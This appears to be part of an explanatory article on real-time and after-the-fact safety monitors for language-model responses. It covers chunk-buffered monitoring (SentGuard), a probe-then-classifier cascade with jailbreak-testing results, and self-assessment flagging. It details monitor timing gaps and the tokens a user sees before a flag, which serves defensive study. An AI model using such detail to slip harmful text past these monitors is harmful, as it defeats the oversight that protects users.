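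### Holding back one chunk at a time

The monitor's delay exposes the user to harmful text only if the provider shows each token immediately. If the provider always held back the latest 22 tokens, the combined smoothing rule above could flag the pesticide answer before any of the instructions appeared. The user would wait an extra 0.44 seconds for the first word and then read at the normal speed.

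*SentGuard*, published in June 2026, builds a monitor around such a buffer. It divides the response into chunks that end at punctuation marks. The paper calls these chunks sentences, but they average only about ten tokens because commas count as endings. While the language model writes the next chunk, the monitor judges the prompt and all the chunks completed so far. The user sees each chunk only after it has passed.

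In the pesticide answer, the harm would begin with chunk 26. The user sees no instructions if the monitor flags the text at the end of that chunk, but sees about ten tokens of them if it flags the text one chunk later.

The training data, StreamSafe, contain about 8,900 complete conversations and 52,600 partial ones. For each harmful response, an annotation marks the earliest sentence with clear evidence of harm. The researchers then label the following prefixes:

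- up to two that end before that sentence, as safe
- up to three that end just after the harm begins, as unsafe
- the complete response, as unsafe

The pesticide answer would therefore have six labels instead of one, concentrated around the onset. A safe response has only two labels, one for a prefix within its first six chunks and one for the whole text. The monitor is a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. It is trained first on complete conversations, then on a mix of complete and partial ones. It outputs its verdict as text, with a risk level and the type of harm.

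The researchers also trained a version on complete responses only, which let them measure what the prefix labels add. The table shows the share of harmful responses flagged within the first one, two and four chunks, and the average position of the first flagged chunk.

| Test set and training labels | First chunk | Two chunks | Four chunks | Average first flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest, complete responses only | 53.9% | 61.3% | 70.8% | 8.9 |
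| WildGuardTest, prefixes added | 83.5% | 88.7% | 92.6% | 2.6 |
| StreamSafe, complete responses only | 49.9% | 66.9% | 91.3% | 2.2 |
| StreamSafe, prefixes added | 54.6% | 89.8% | 96.3% | 1.7 |

These large gains suggest that training only on complete responses makes a monitor slow, but the comparison omits false alarms. A monitor that had simply become quicker to flag anything would also show gains that persist at later chunks, so their persistence doesn't establish, as the paper argues, that they are more than a shift in threshold. The second version also trained on about eight times as many examples, and the comparison counts flags during a harmless opening as successes.

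Averaged over five test sets, the finished monitor flagged 90.5% of harmful responses within two chunks and 7.41% of safe responses at some point. Its false-alarm rate ranged from 4.5% on WildGuardTest to 15.2% on SafeRLHF. These figures include "uncertain" verdicts as flags. If those verdicts were ignored, the monitor would raise fewer falsealarms but catch less harm. The test sets contain many borderline answers, so the false-alarm rate should be lower in ordinary use, but it would have to be far lower before a provider could let the monitor end responses by itself.

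On complete responses, the monitor's average F1 was 88.7%, just ahead of the Qwen team's 8-billion-parameter full-response classifier at 88.5%. That lead comes from StreamSafe, the test set drawn from the monitor's own training source. On the other four sets, the monitor averaged 86.2%, slightly below the Qwen classifier's 86.8%, which is still a good result for a model half the size.

Checking chunks also requires fewer calls to the monitor. An average response of 160 tokens takes 16 calls, compared with 160 for a monitor that scores every token. The difference in computation is less than tenfold, because a token-level monitor needs only one short step per token, while each of the 16 calls writes out a verdict.

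Each call to the monitor took 36 milliseconds. If the language model stopped for each one, the calls would add 576 milliseconds to a response. Running them while the model writes the next chunk reduces the added time to 36 milliseconds, for the final check, at speeds of up to 160 tokens a second. At 320 tokens a second, the model writes a chunk faster than the monitor can check one, and the added time rises to about 100 milliseconds. These delays come from simulated replays of finished responses, and they measure how much later the response ends, not how long the user waits for the first words. At 50 tokens a second, the user would wait about a quarter of a second for the first chunk to be written and checked.

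### Asking a second classifier

A provider can respond to a doubtful score by consulting a better classifier. The production system of Cunningham and colleagues, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, does this when its linear probe's score exceeds a threshold. A classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 judges the exchange as well, and the system combines the two logits:

z_final = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier

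If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives -4, the combined score is -0.7, so the response continues at a threshold of 0. If the classifier gives 1 instead, the combined score is 1.55 and the response stops. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* compares this escalation to referring a request to a manager when the older system might have refused it.

In the shadow deployment of December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic for a second check, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries, which would have been refused. A probe that ended responses by itself at the same threshold would stop about 110 times as many.

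Combining the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier also helps because the two make different mistakes. On attack data, the Haiku classifier's scores correlated less with the probe's than with another text classifier's. Averaging the probe's and the Haiku classifier's scores let fewer attacks through than using either alone.

The paper compares this system with three earlier designs. Cost is relative to the first.

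| System | Cost | High-risk jailbreaks found per million attempts | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and responses | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about 40 times less compute than running one exchange classifier on all traffic. Sending only 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier reduces compute by a factor of up to 18, and most of the remaining reduction comes from a newer, more efficient classifier. The final system's refusal rate is somewhat higher than that of the two systems before it.

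The evidence on robustness is weaker than it looks in the table. Testers found one high-risk jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts and 1,700 hours of work. With one success, the true rate could plausibly be from near zero to 28 per million, a range that includes the rates of all the other systems. Reassuringly, no tester found a jailbreak that worked on all eight target questions.

All these figures come from the January 2026 version of the paper. The conference abstract by Cunningham and colleagues reports a 5.4-fold saving and a 0.036% refusal rate, which match the third system in the table, the cascade without a probe.

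Neither version reports how many tokens pass between the onset and the final decision. A second classifier takes time, so the provider has to choose whether to keep showing text while it runs. OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol can pause the response during such a review. Only one exchange in twenty is escalated, so a pause of about a second seems worthwhile to avoid showing the text during the review.

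### Judging the conversation afterwards

Any monitor that has to decide early and rarely interrupt will miss some harm. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a further check that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each response, the system adds a short instruction, and Claude assesses the safety of the conversation it just had. The assessment records whether a request was potentially harmful, the kind of harm, whether Claude refused, a priority for human review and a one-sentence explanation. This takes little computation because Claude has already processed the conversation and only has to read the instruction and write a few tokens.

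On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%. It flagged 94% of the high-priority conversations. The 78% doesn't account for misuse that the stronger classifier missed.

A 1% false-positive rate would be far too high for stopping responses, since it is 20 times the share of queries the two-stage system would refuse. It is tolerable for flagging conversations because no user loses an answer and reviewers can start with the highest-priority conversations. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, the system only marks conversations for investigation, and Anthropic relies on its real-time safeguards for blocking.

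A monitor that waits until the response is complete does not have to judge a prefix. It assesses the same text that an exchange-level label covers, so nobody has to decide where the harm began. It can take into account an ending that makes an alarming opening harmless, or pieces of a recipe scattered over several answers. Zhang and colleagues report that assessing completed responses has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed and has helped them improve their other classifiers. A provider could also use a flag raised at this stage to restrict an account before the next request.

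However, the user already has the answer by the time self-assessment starts. In the pesticide example, it would start after token 400, when all 150 tokens of instructions were already on the screen. Flagging the first answer may still prevent most of the harm if the user needs many answers over several days, but it comes too late if the user needed only that recipe.
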